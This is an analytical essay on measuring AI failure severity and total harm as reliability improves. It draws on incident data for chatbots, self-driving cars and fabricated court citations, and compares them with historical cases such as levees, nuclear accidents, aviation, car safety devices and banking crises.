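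In both cases that could be classified, chatbots and cars, the failure rate fell and the number of failures rose. The chatbot result is less certain because it assumes that every company's chatbot improved as much as OpenAI's, whose share of bad replies on this subject fell from about 60% in early 2025 to about 8% by the end of the year. A calculation that allows for errors in the estimates gives "mitigating" a weight of 59% for chatbots and 91% for cars.

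The April 2026 preprint of the same paper classified chatbots as escalating. It measured exposure by the number of people who used chatbots for emotional support, which rose from 64 million to 88 million. It measured harm using incident databases, and that harm appeared to grow by several orders of magnitude. The revised version shows how unreliable such counts are. A search of the OECD's monitor found eight matching incidents in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

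Deliberate harm is difficult to classify because attackers don't report their failures. To know whether attacks on banks have become more dangerous, we would need the number of attempts as well as the number of breaches. The breach counts are also hard to interpret. In Verizon's annual data, breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large financial firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall at large firms probably reflects changes in who supplied the data. Facial recognition data is also incomplete, because nobody systematically counts the searches state and local police run.

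The method counts events without weighting them by severity, so a chatbot reply that the user ignored counts as much as one that contributed to a death. A "mitigating" result therefore shows that failures are becoming rarer per use, which is only the premise of the severity claim. To test the claim itself, an analyst would have to apply the method to losses instead of events.

The scam figures allow a rough version of this, because the FBI records how much money people lose. Complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Total losses rose by 32%, but the average loss per complaint fell by 13%, from about $137,000 to $118,000. These figures cover all investment fraud, whether or not it involved AI, so they are not a test of AI failures, but they do show that total losses can rise while the average loss falls.

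### What the weights do to the trend

Most AI incidents have no dollar figure, so anyone calculating a severity-weighted total has to choose the weights. The tracker's ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse.

Suppose a database records 180 mild, 18 serious and 2 severe incidents in the first year, and 255, 40 and 5 in the second, while use grows fivefold. Weighting these incidents by 1, 10 and 100 gives a total of 560 (180 + 180 + 200) in the first year and 1,155 (255 + 400 + 500) in the second. The count rises by 50%, from 200 to 300, and the weighted total rises by 106%, but the weighted total per unit of use falls by 59%.

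In this example, both claims are true. Incidents per unit of use fall by 70%, the average incident becomes 38% more severe, and total harm more than doubles because use has grown so much. Someone who saw only the fall in harm per use would correctly conclude that the technology was becoming much safer.

The table repeats the calculation with weights of 1, 3 and 10, then adds a single event with a weight of 1,000.

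| Weights | Year 1 total | Year 2 total | Change in total | Change in average severity | Change in total per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 560 | 1,155 | +106% | +38% | −59% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 254 | 425 | +67% | +12% | −67% |
| 1, 10, 100, plus one event in year 2 | 560 | 2,155 | +285% | +156% | −23% |
| 1, 3, 10, plus one event in year 2 | 254 | 1,425 | +461% | +273% | +12% |
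| 1, 10, 100, plus one event in year 1 | 1,560 | 1,155 | −26% | −50% | −85% |

Scoring the same incidents with flatter weights cuts the rise in average severity from 38% to 12%. Analysts can therefore find support for their existing view of whether failures are getting worse by choosing steeper or flatter weights.

The single event matters even more. If it happens in the second year, the average incident becomes 2.6 times as severe under the steeper weights. If it happens a year earlier, average severity halves and total harm falls, so both claims fail. With the flatter weights, the event also turns a large fall in harm per use into a small rise.

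It would be better to report the trend both with and without such an event than to leave it out as an exception, because the worry about delegation is largely about exceptions. It would also be better to set the weights before looking at the data.

### Why the average severity settles slowly

If severities are heavy-tailed, as losses from nuclear accidents are, even a large number of incidents may not give a reliable average. For example, if severities follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.2, the true average is 6. Incidents with a severity above about 116 contribute 39% of that average, but only about one in 300 incidents is that severe.

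A year with 300 incidents has a 37% chance of including none of these very severe incidents. Its average severity will then typically be around 3.7, well below the true figure. If a second year is similar but includes one incident with a severity of 1,000, its average will be around 7. Severity would seem to have nearly doubled, although the incidents in both years came from the same distribution.

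Collecting more data helps little. For ordinary data, the typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many incidents. With a tail index of 1.2, the error shrinks only with the sixth root, so halving it takes 64 times as many. Starting from 300 incidents, that would mean 19,200, about 13 times as many as the tracker held in June 2026. With a tail index of 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the measured average tends to keep growing as incidents accumulate, which someone could easily mistake for a worsening trend.

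Some kinds of harm appear much more concentrated than others in the tracker's data. Giudici and colleagues adapted the Gini index, usually a measure of income inequality, to the tracker's ratings and found that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. Environmental harm is an extreme case, because the tracker lists only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level. Damage to property and infrastructure is more relevant to agents with access to live systems, and if a handful of cases accounts for most of that damage, its yearly average will vary widely for the reasons above.

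A severity scale with a top level hides some of this. If a $50 million outage and a $5 billion outage both get the highest rating, the average rating will look more stable than the losses are.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Records of one kind of failure avoid some of these problems. Lawyers who use AI to write legal documents sometimes submit citations to cases that don't exist, or quotations that no judge wrote. Atherton's list for early 2026 includes lawyers sanctioned by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit over alleged fake citations, and a Justice Department attorney who reportedly used AI to write a brief with made-up quotations. These incidents belong to a group of ten in which AI damaged the credibility of a formal document. The group also includes a draft of South Africa's national AI policy with references that apparently didn't exist.

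Fake legal citations are unusually easy to confirm, because anyone can look up whether a case exists and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do so. A count of them is therefore likely to miss fewer failures than a count of bad medical advice. But it still can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody records how many filings lawyers write with AI.

Suppose lawyers file 50,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 1% contain a fake citation. A few years later they file a million, and 0.1% do. The number of filings with fake citations doubles from 500 to 1,000, although the failure rate has fallen tenfold. If lawyers had still filed only 50,000, the same doubling would mean that the failure rate had doubled too, so a rising count alone doesn't show whether the failure rate rose or fell.

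Even with a denominator, the rate would depend as much on how carefully lawyers check citations as on how often the software invents them. A fake citation reaches the court only if the lawyer doesn't check it, so the rate could rise because better tools have made lawyers less careful. The delegation argument sets aside this attention problem.

Sanctions are a poor measure of severity because judges set them partly according to how the lawyer behaved. A lawyer who admits the mistake at once may pay less than one who defends it, even if both did the same harm to their clients. The cost to the other side and the effect on the case would be better measures. A rising count of fake citations could support the total-harm claim if the average harm and the share that courts detect stayed about the same. To support the severity claim, a researcher would have to show that lawyers used AI for more important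 filings as it improved, and that the resulting mistakes did more harm.

### Crashes of self-driving cars

Unlike the court record, the data on self-driving cars come from mandatory reports and can be compared with an estimate of miles driven. Since 2021, US regulators have required certain companies to report crashes that caused specified damage or injuries if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of impact.

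Using these reports, Mengesha and colleagues find that the crash rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Reports still nearly doubled because the number of miles more than tripled. The AI Incident Database had just four matching incidents in each year, so it showed neither the rise in crashes nor the fall in the rate.

The mileage is still uncertain. The April preprint treated an industry estimate of 145 million miles as one year's driving, while the revised version treats it as a running total. With the preprint's figures, the rate falls by only 7%, from 6.7 crashes per million miles to 6.3. The revised estimate for 2025 relies on mileage published by Waymo, the largest operator, and on a guess at Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, which is the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using only one or the other would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 for 2025,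 so the revised rate falls either way.

Waymo accounts for 68% of the crash reports but only about 49% of the miles. If the two shares cover the same period, which they may not, its cars have more than twice as many reported crashes per mile as everyone else's. Road type may explain part of the difference, because a company that drives in crowded cities will have more minor collisions than one that drives mainly on highways.

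Most of the reported crashes damaged property and injured nobody, and the April preprint attributes most of the increase between 2024 and 2025 to such crashes. This gives no sign that the average crash became more severe. If average severity stayed the same, total harm from self-driving cars rose by about 90%, which supports the simplest form of the total-harm claim. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis should subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had instead.

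Waymo's move to freeways could change the severity result. Freeways have no pedestrians or junctions, so crashes there may be rarer, but higher speeds make each crash more dangerous. If the company expanded to freeways because its cars had a good record in cities, that would be an example of the delegation the argument describes.

Suppose cars crash five times per million miles in the city, with serious injuries in 2% of crashes, and once per million miles on freeways, with serious injuries in 10%. A company that drives 100 million city miles has 500 crashes, ten of them serious. If it moves half of those miles to freeways, it has 300 crashes, ten of them serious. The crash rate falls by 40%, and the severity claim holds because the share of crashes that are serious rises from 2% to 3.3%, but the number of serious crashes doesn't change. That number would rise only if the company drove more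 miles or its cars had more serious crashes per freeway mile than this example assumes.

Crash reports that gave the injury level, the type of road and the miles driven on each type would let researchers distinguish these cases. They could then compare city driving before and after the expansion to check whether the cars had improved, and measure separately what the freeway miles added. A comparison with human drivers would also need to separate city and freeway driving, since human averages also mix slow city collisions with fast freeway ones.

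## What happened to severity when other technologies became more reliable

Records of AI failures go back only a few years, and most omit either how much the systems were used or how large the losses were. Records of floods, reactor accidents, plane crashes and car crashes go back much further, and economists have studied what banks do when markets stay calm. These histories can show whether failures became worse as they became rarer, whether total harm rose, and whether people took more risks because they felt safer.

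### Towns behind levees

A levee is a riverside bank that stops every flood up to a certain height, but a higher flood goes over the top. The geographer Gilbert White pointed out in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that the loss is then as large as it can be, whereas a reservoir or a deepened channel still prevents part of the damage.

Suppose a town has ten small floods a century, costing $1 million each, and one great flood costing $20 million. It loses $30 million a century, or about $2.7 million per flood. A levee then stops the ten small floods. Average severity rises more than sevenfold, to $20 million, by the selection route, because only the great flood remains. The total falls by a third. It would return to $30 million only if the value of the property in the great flood's path grew by half.

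White thought that levees apparently caused no major changes in how cities used their land, although people often credit him with the idea that levees attract this extra building. He did think that federal flood protection drew new occupants onto some flood plains. He suggested, on what he called meager evidence, that reservoirs and channel works might attract enough building to raise average annual losses. He also blamed public relief, which paid for part of the damage and so encouraged people to stay or move in.

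In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues later measured development behind US levees by combining a national levee database with decades of annual land-cover maps. After a levee was built, urban area on the protected flood plain expanded 62% faster than before, compared with 29% faster in the surrounding county. The effect weakened over time and has reversed since the late 1970s, a change they attribute to laws that restrict building on flood plains.

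The 62% is a change in the speed of growth, so it may add fairly little to what a flood can destroy. If a town had been growing each year by 1% of its original size, 30 years at the faster rate would make it 49% larger. If its growth had sped up by 29%, like the county's, it would be 39% larger. The town would therefore end up only about 7% bigger than if it had matched the county's speedup. But an average can hide extreme cases. Nicholas Pinter, a geologist quoted by UC Davis, calls the levee at Natomas, near Sacramento, a "field-of-dreams levee" because it was built before the development it was meant to protect. He thinks levees make sense where people and property are concentrated, valuable and already there.

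The extra building doesn't prove that total harm rose. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the same researchers acknowledge that they measured urban expansion, not flood risk. Results also differ between measures of exposure. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) find that house prices rose in areas protected after the US Flood Control Act of 1936, but their estimates show population density rising or falling depending on the statistical method.

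Their economic model adds a reason people might build in dangerous places. If a government can't credibly promise to stop adding protection, people expect it to protect whatever they build. In the model, such a government builds a much larger levee system than one that can commit to a plan, and three to four times as many people move onto the flood plain.

### Nuclear accidents and one very large loss

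Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and estimated what each cost. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million (in 2013 dollars) per operating reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and then stayed roughly level at two or three per 1,000 reactor-years.

The median cost of accidents above the $20 million threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the later losses had a much heavier tail, close to a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.55. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

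So a typical accident became milder, while the largest ones came to account for most of the total losses. Whether the average became worse depends on how large an accident can get, because a Pareto distribution with an index below 1 has an infinite average unless losses have an upper limit. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much.

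Total damage was higher after 1980 than before, which fits the total-harm claim, but only because Fukushima cost more than all the other accidents combined. If the record had ended in 2010, total damage would have been about 40% of what it was by 2014. There were also many more reactors after 1980, and they ran for more years, so the number of incidents could rise even while the rate per reactor fell. An earlier analysis, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), counts an average of 0.55 incidents a year in the industry's early decades, 3.6 between the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two after Chernobyl.

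The data have several weaknesses. Wheatley and colleagues relied on published sources, including news reports in English, so they probably missed some smaller accidents. They acknowledge that companies may have reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost even if the plants hadn't changed. They count some accidents at mines and fuel factories, but divide the total by the number of reactors. Their cost figures combine cleanup, lost output, fines, evacuation and $6 million per death, so the size of a loss depends partly on how a government responds. The comparison of severity before and after 1980 uses only 44 accidents in one period and 59 in the other.

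Some nuclear experts object to any such statistics because every reactor is different and the industry makes changes after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers routinely estimate losses for groups of customers who also learn from their accidents. But they describe the uncertainty in their forecasts as tremendous.

They also suggest that very large accidents, which they call "dragon kings," follow a pattern of their own, in which one failure leads to another until nobody can control the outcome. The four largest radiation releases in their data stand well apart from the rest, although only 15 releases were large enough to include in the test. The evidence from dollar losses is weaker. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest accidents are outliers, but notes that the shape of the data weakens its tests.

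Two of those four releases, from Three Mile Island and from a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in 1957, came before the safety reforms of the 1980s, so the reforms can't have created the runaway accidents. They may have prevented a larger share of moderate accidents than of runaway ones, which is again the selection route. The study offers no evidence that operators took more risks because accidents had become rarer, and the number of reactors leveled off around 1990.

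### Larger aircraft and fewer deaths

Airlines carry more people per crash than they used to, but a far smaller share of their passengers die. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at MIT, estimates that a passenger's risk of death worldwide was one per 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977 and one per 13.4 million from 2018 to 2022, according to figures quoted by MIT News.

The risk per boarding fell about 38-fold, so total deaths could have risen only if boardings had grown by more than that. More than four billion passengers flew in 2017 (Barnett 2020, *Aviation Safety*). Growth of 38-fold would mean that only about 110 million people a year flew in the earlier period, but the real number was several times that. The total-harm claim therefore fails for airline passengers, even though safer flying probably persuaded many more people to fly.

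Larger aircraft raised the number of people a single crash could kill. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970, and in 1977 two of them collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, still the highest death toll of any aviation accident. But putting more people on each plane doesn't by itself increase total deaths. If an airline carries 30 million passengers on planes with 100 people each and has one crash per 100,000 flights, with no survivors, it has three crashes and 300 deaths. If it moves everyone to planes with 300 people and the crash rate per flight stays the same, it has one crash and still 300 deaths. Any improvement in the crash rate reduces that total.

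The same arithmetic could apply to AI delegation if people combined small tasks into larger ones without asking for more work overall. Usage evidence suggests that they also ask for more work overall.

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang measure risk in a way that doesn't depend on aircraft size. They add up the proportion of passengers killed in each accident and divide by the number of flights. An accident that kills everyone counts as 1, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. The large US airlines they studied had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996, and the proportions added up to 6.63. On average, a fatal accident killed about 44% of the passengers on board.

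That risk was 60% higher than in the previous decade, but the difference could have been due to chance. Even with data from tens of millions of flights, we can't tell whether such a rare failure has become moderately more or less common. A single year is even less informative. Only eight passengers died on scheduled flights in 2017, but Barnett warns that annual death tolls from rare disasters vary widely.

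### Whether minor incidents predict fatal ones

Among major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996, those with more nonfatal incidents and accidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. Barnett and Wang tested whether minor incidents could be used to judge an airline's safety, since fatal crashes are so rare. The correlation with the risk of passenger deaths was −0.10 for incidents alone, −0.29 for nonfatal accidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents.

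The negative sign probably means little, because a correlation of −0.34 could easily arise by chance even with 30 airlines, and there were fewer major airlines than that. More usefully, the data showed no sign of the expected positive relationship. A longer comparison doesn't show one either. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on major US airlines, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

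One possible explanation is that careful airlines report more incidents. Another is that many minor incidents have little to do with the causes of fatal crashes. Similarly, a company that counts how often its AI agents misname files may learn little about how often they will delete a database, and deletions may not become rarer when misnamed files do.

Near misses of the same kind as the disaster should be more informative. US airports recorded 199 runway incidents in the most serious category from 1994 to 2007, and three fatal ones. For an AI agent, the equivalent near miss would be an attempted deletion that a permission check blocked. Barnett and Wang say that safety professionals should learn whatever they can from nonfatal events, but they object to using the number of such events to measure an airline's safety.

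### Seat belts, brakes and stability control

The best-known claim about risk compensation comes from *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), in which the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices that US law had begun to require, such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that drivers' responses and other offsetting effects canceled virtually all of this gain. His figures over time suggested that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians, and that nonfatal accidents increased.

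Even if Peltzman was right, his result runs against the severity claim. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the wearer, but no less likely. If the wearer then drives faster, crashes become more common and, for people in cars, milder on average. The closest equivalent to a seat belt for an AI agent is a backup. Pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, correspond to people who didn't choose to use the agent but whose data it can reach.

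We can express the size of the response as an offset:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected if behavior stayed the same)

If engineers expect a device to prevent 20% of deaths and it prevents 15%, the offset is 25%. An offset of 100% means that the device did not reduce deaths overall, and a larger one means that it increased them. Peltzman's estimate was close to 100%.

Later work on seat belts found much less risk compensation. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall. The reduction was smaller than the government had estimated, but the paper found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. So a benefit smaller than engineers predicted doesn't prove risk compensation, because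 the prediction may have been too optimistic.

Anti-lock brakes give more support to Peltzman. They stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. In a Munich experiment by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, published in 1994, some of a company's taxis had anti-lock brakes and others didn't. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and observers judged that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully.

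A larger US government evaluation by Kahane and Dang (2009), *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% in passenger cars but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. The share of crashes that were fatal therefore rose by about 6%, which fits the severity claim. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road increased. Some of the increase may be due to careless driving, and some may be due to drivers who could still steer in an emergency and swerved off the road.

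Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, had the opposite effect on severity. In another government evaluation, Sivinski (2011) estimated that it reduced all crashes of passenger cars by 5% and fatal ones by 23%. The share of crashes that were fatal fell by about 19%, so neither claim holds. Drivers may have had little reason to change how they drove, because the system rarely acts in ordinary driving and many people don't know their car has it. It also targets loss of control, which causes many of the worst crashes.

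Risk compensation appears to be especially strong in professional stock-car racing, where several studies have found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. A racing driver who gives up speed for safety loses to one who doesn't, much like an AI developer in the models of competition.

### Calm markets and banking crises

In finance, the evidence concerns periods that merely look safe. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) studied stock markets in 60 countries, using up to 211 years of records. They measured volatility, which is how much prices fluctuate, and compared it with its long-term trend. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, though the level of volatility didn't. During those periods, lending grew excessively and banks took on more debt relative to their own capital.

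A bank's risk limits can produce this response automatically. Suppose a bank sets its holdings so that a typical bad day costs at most $10 million. If measured volatility halves, the bank can double its holdings and still stay within the limit. If prices then fall by 20%, it loses twice as much as it would have with its original holdings.

This history comes closest to the total-harm claim, because crises became both more likely and potentially larger after a quiet period. *When Credit Bites Back* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2013) found that recessions were deeper and recoveries slower when lending had grown more during the preceding boom. But neither study totals the losses and subtracts what people gained from the extra lending.

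A market can be calm without being safer. Banks treated a lack of recent losses as evidence that losses had become unlikely, like a user in the delegation model whose confidence exceeds the system's reliability. A user who expands an agent's authority after a month without visible mistakes could be making the same error.

### Which claim held

The table compares the histories, with the three car technologies listed separately because their results differ.

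| History | How often failures occurred | Severity | Total harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levees | Fewer floods behind the levee | Higher per flood | Depends on how much people build | Severity claim holds, total unclear |
| Nuclear power | Fewer accidents per reactor | Lower median, much heavier tail | Higher after 1980, because of Fukushima | Both may hold, but one accident decides the total |
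| Airlines | Far fewer deaths per boarding | Larger planes put more lives at stake | Lower | Total-harm claim fails |
| Seat belts | No clear change in crashes | Lower for people in cars | Lower in later research | Neither claim holds |
| Anti-lock brakes | 6% fewer crashes | Slightly larger share fatal | Almost no change in fatal crashes | Severity claim holds slightly |
| Stability control | 5% fewer crashes | Smaller share fatal | Fewer fatal crashes | Neither claim holds |
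| Calm markets | Fewer small losses, then more crises | Deeper recessions after lending booms | Not measured | Total may rise, but the safety was only apparent |

The evidence supports the severity claim better than the total-harm claim, as the theory suggests. The severity claim holds most clearly behind levees, but average severity there would rise even if nobody built another house.

### What made the difference

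Several things separate the histories in which harm fell from the others, although so few cases can't show how much each one mattered.

The severity of the remaining failures depended partly on whether the safety measure prevented the worst failures or only the mild ones. Levees stop small floods but not the largest ones, while stability control in cars works best against a particularly deadly kind of crash. Aviation regulators demand more reliability where more lives are at stake. US guidance allows a catastrophic system failure about once per million flight hours on the smallest private planes, but only about once per billion on airliners. In effect, this is the delegation model's rule that a thousandfold increase in stakes requires a thousandfold reduction in the failure rate.

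Limits on exposure also seem to matter. Ding and colleagues credit flood-plain laws with reversing the growth behind levees, although they base this on timing rather than an experiment. Such a law works even when residents misjudge the risk. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a limit on which systems it can reach, however good its record.

Accident investigation is harder to assess. Airlines learned a great deal from crashes. Nuclear engineers also redesigned plants and procedures after major accidents, including Three Mile Island, but that did not prevent Fukushima. Investigation probably works best when there are many accidents with recurring causes, and an industry that has one enormous accident every few decades has much less to learn from.

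Who bears the loss also varies. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, ticket sales for flights on that type of plane fell by 36% within two weeks, according to Barnett and Wang. Passengers feared for their own safety, and airlines lost money when they stayed away. The pressure to avoid losses is weaker for banks and for people who build on flood plains, because public rescues and relief cover some of their losses. Wheatley and colleagues make the same point about nuclear operators, since taxpayers usually pay for the largest accidents. White suggested flood insurance with premiums based on the hazard, so that owners would notice the danger before a flood.

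Even people who bear the loss themselves are not always cautious. Racing drivers risk their own lives, yet they drive more recklessly in safer cars because they value winning.

### How closely AI delegation resembles these cases

Cars are the closest match to AI in how individuals respond to safer technology. Drivers decide every day how fast to go, much as users decide how much to let an agent do. But a driver can't give a car ten times as much to do by changing a setting. Ordinary roads limit how much drivers can offset added safety by taking more risk, which may be one reason seat belts still saved lives.

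People who live behind a levee may forget that the river is there, just as users may forget that an agent can reach a live database. In both cases, exposure can build up for years before a failure reveals it. But a town grows slowly enough for a government to notice the new houses and pass a law, whereas a software company may give an agent access to customers' accounts in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing.

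Aviation is the most encouraging precedent for AI, but probably the least similar. An airliner makes much the same kinds of flight throughout its life, and regulators must approve the design before it carries passengers. AI agents get new tasks all the time, and their incident records often omit how much authority the agents had. Waymo's cars are closer to aviation, because their operator controls where they drive and must report certain crashes. The airline history shows that total harm can fall while use grows enormously, but not that this will happen without the approval and investigation that airlines have.

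Finance is closer to AI in speed. Banks can enlarge their positions within hours, and if they use similar rules, they may all do so at once. With AI, a developer can also give the same model more authority across thousands of companies with one update, and any weakness in the model spreads just as fast. Airlines have had a slower version of this problem. The same flight-control software contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, five months apart, which killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the plane.

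Fast expansion also produces evidence quickly. Suppose a new default gives an agent more authority for 100,000 users, who each run ten tasks a day. A failure that occurs once in a million independent tasks should appear about once on the first day, whereas an airline with 1,000 flights a day would need nearly three years to make a million flights. The company can then withdraw the authority from every copy of the agent within minutes, while a city can't easily remove the houses behind its levee.

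That advantage disappears if nobody reports the failure or if failures aren't independent. A change to a widely used website could make every copy of the agent take the same wrong action on the same morning. A million successful tasks the day before wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the website hadn't changed yet.
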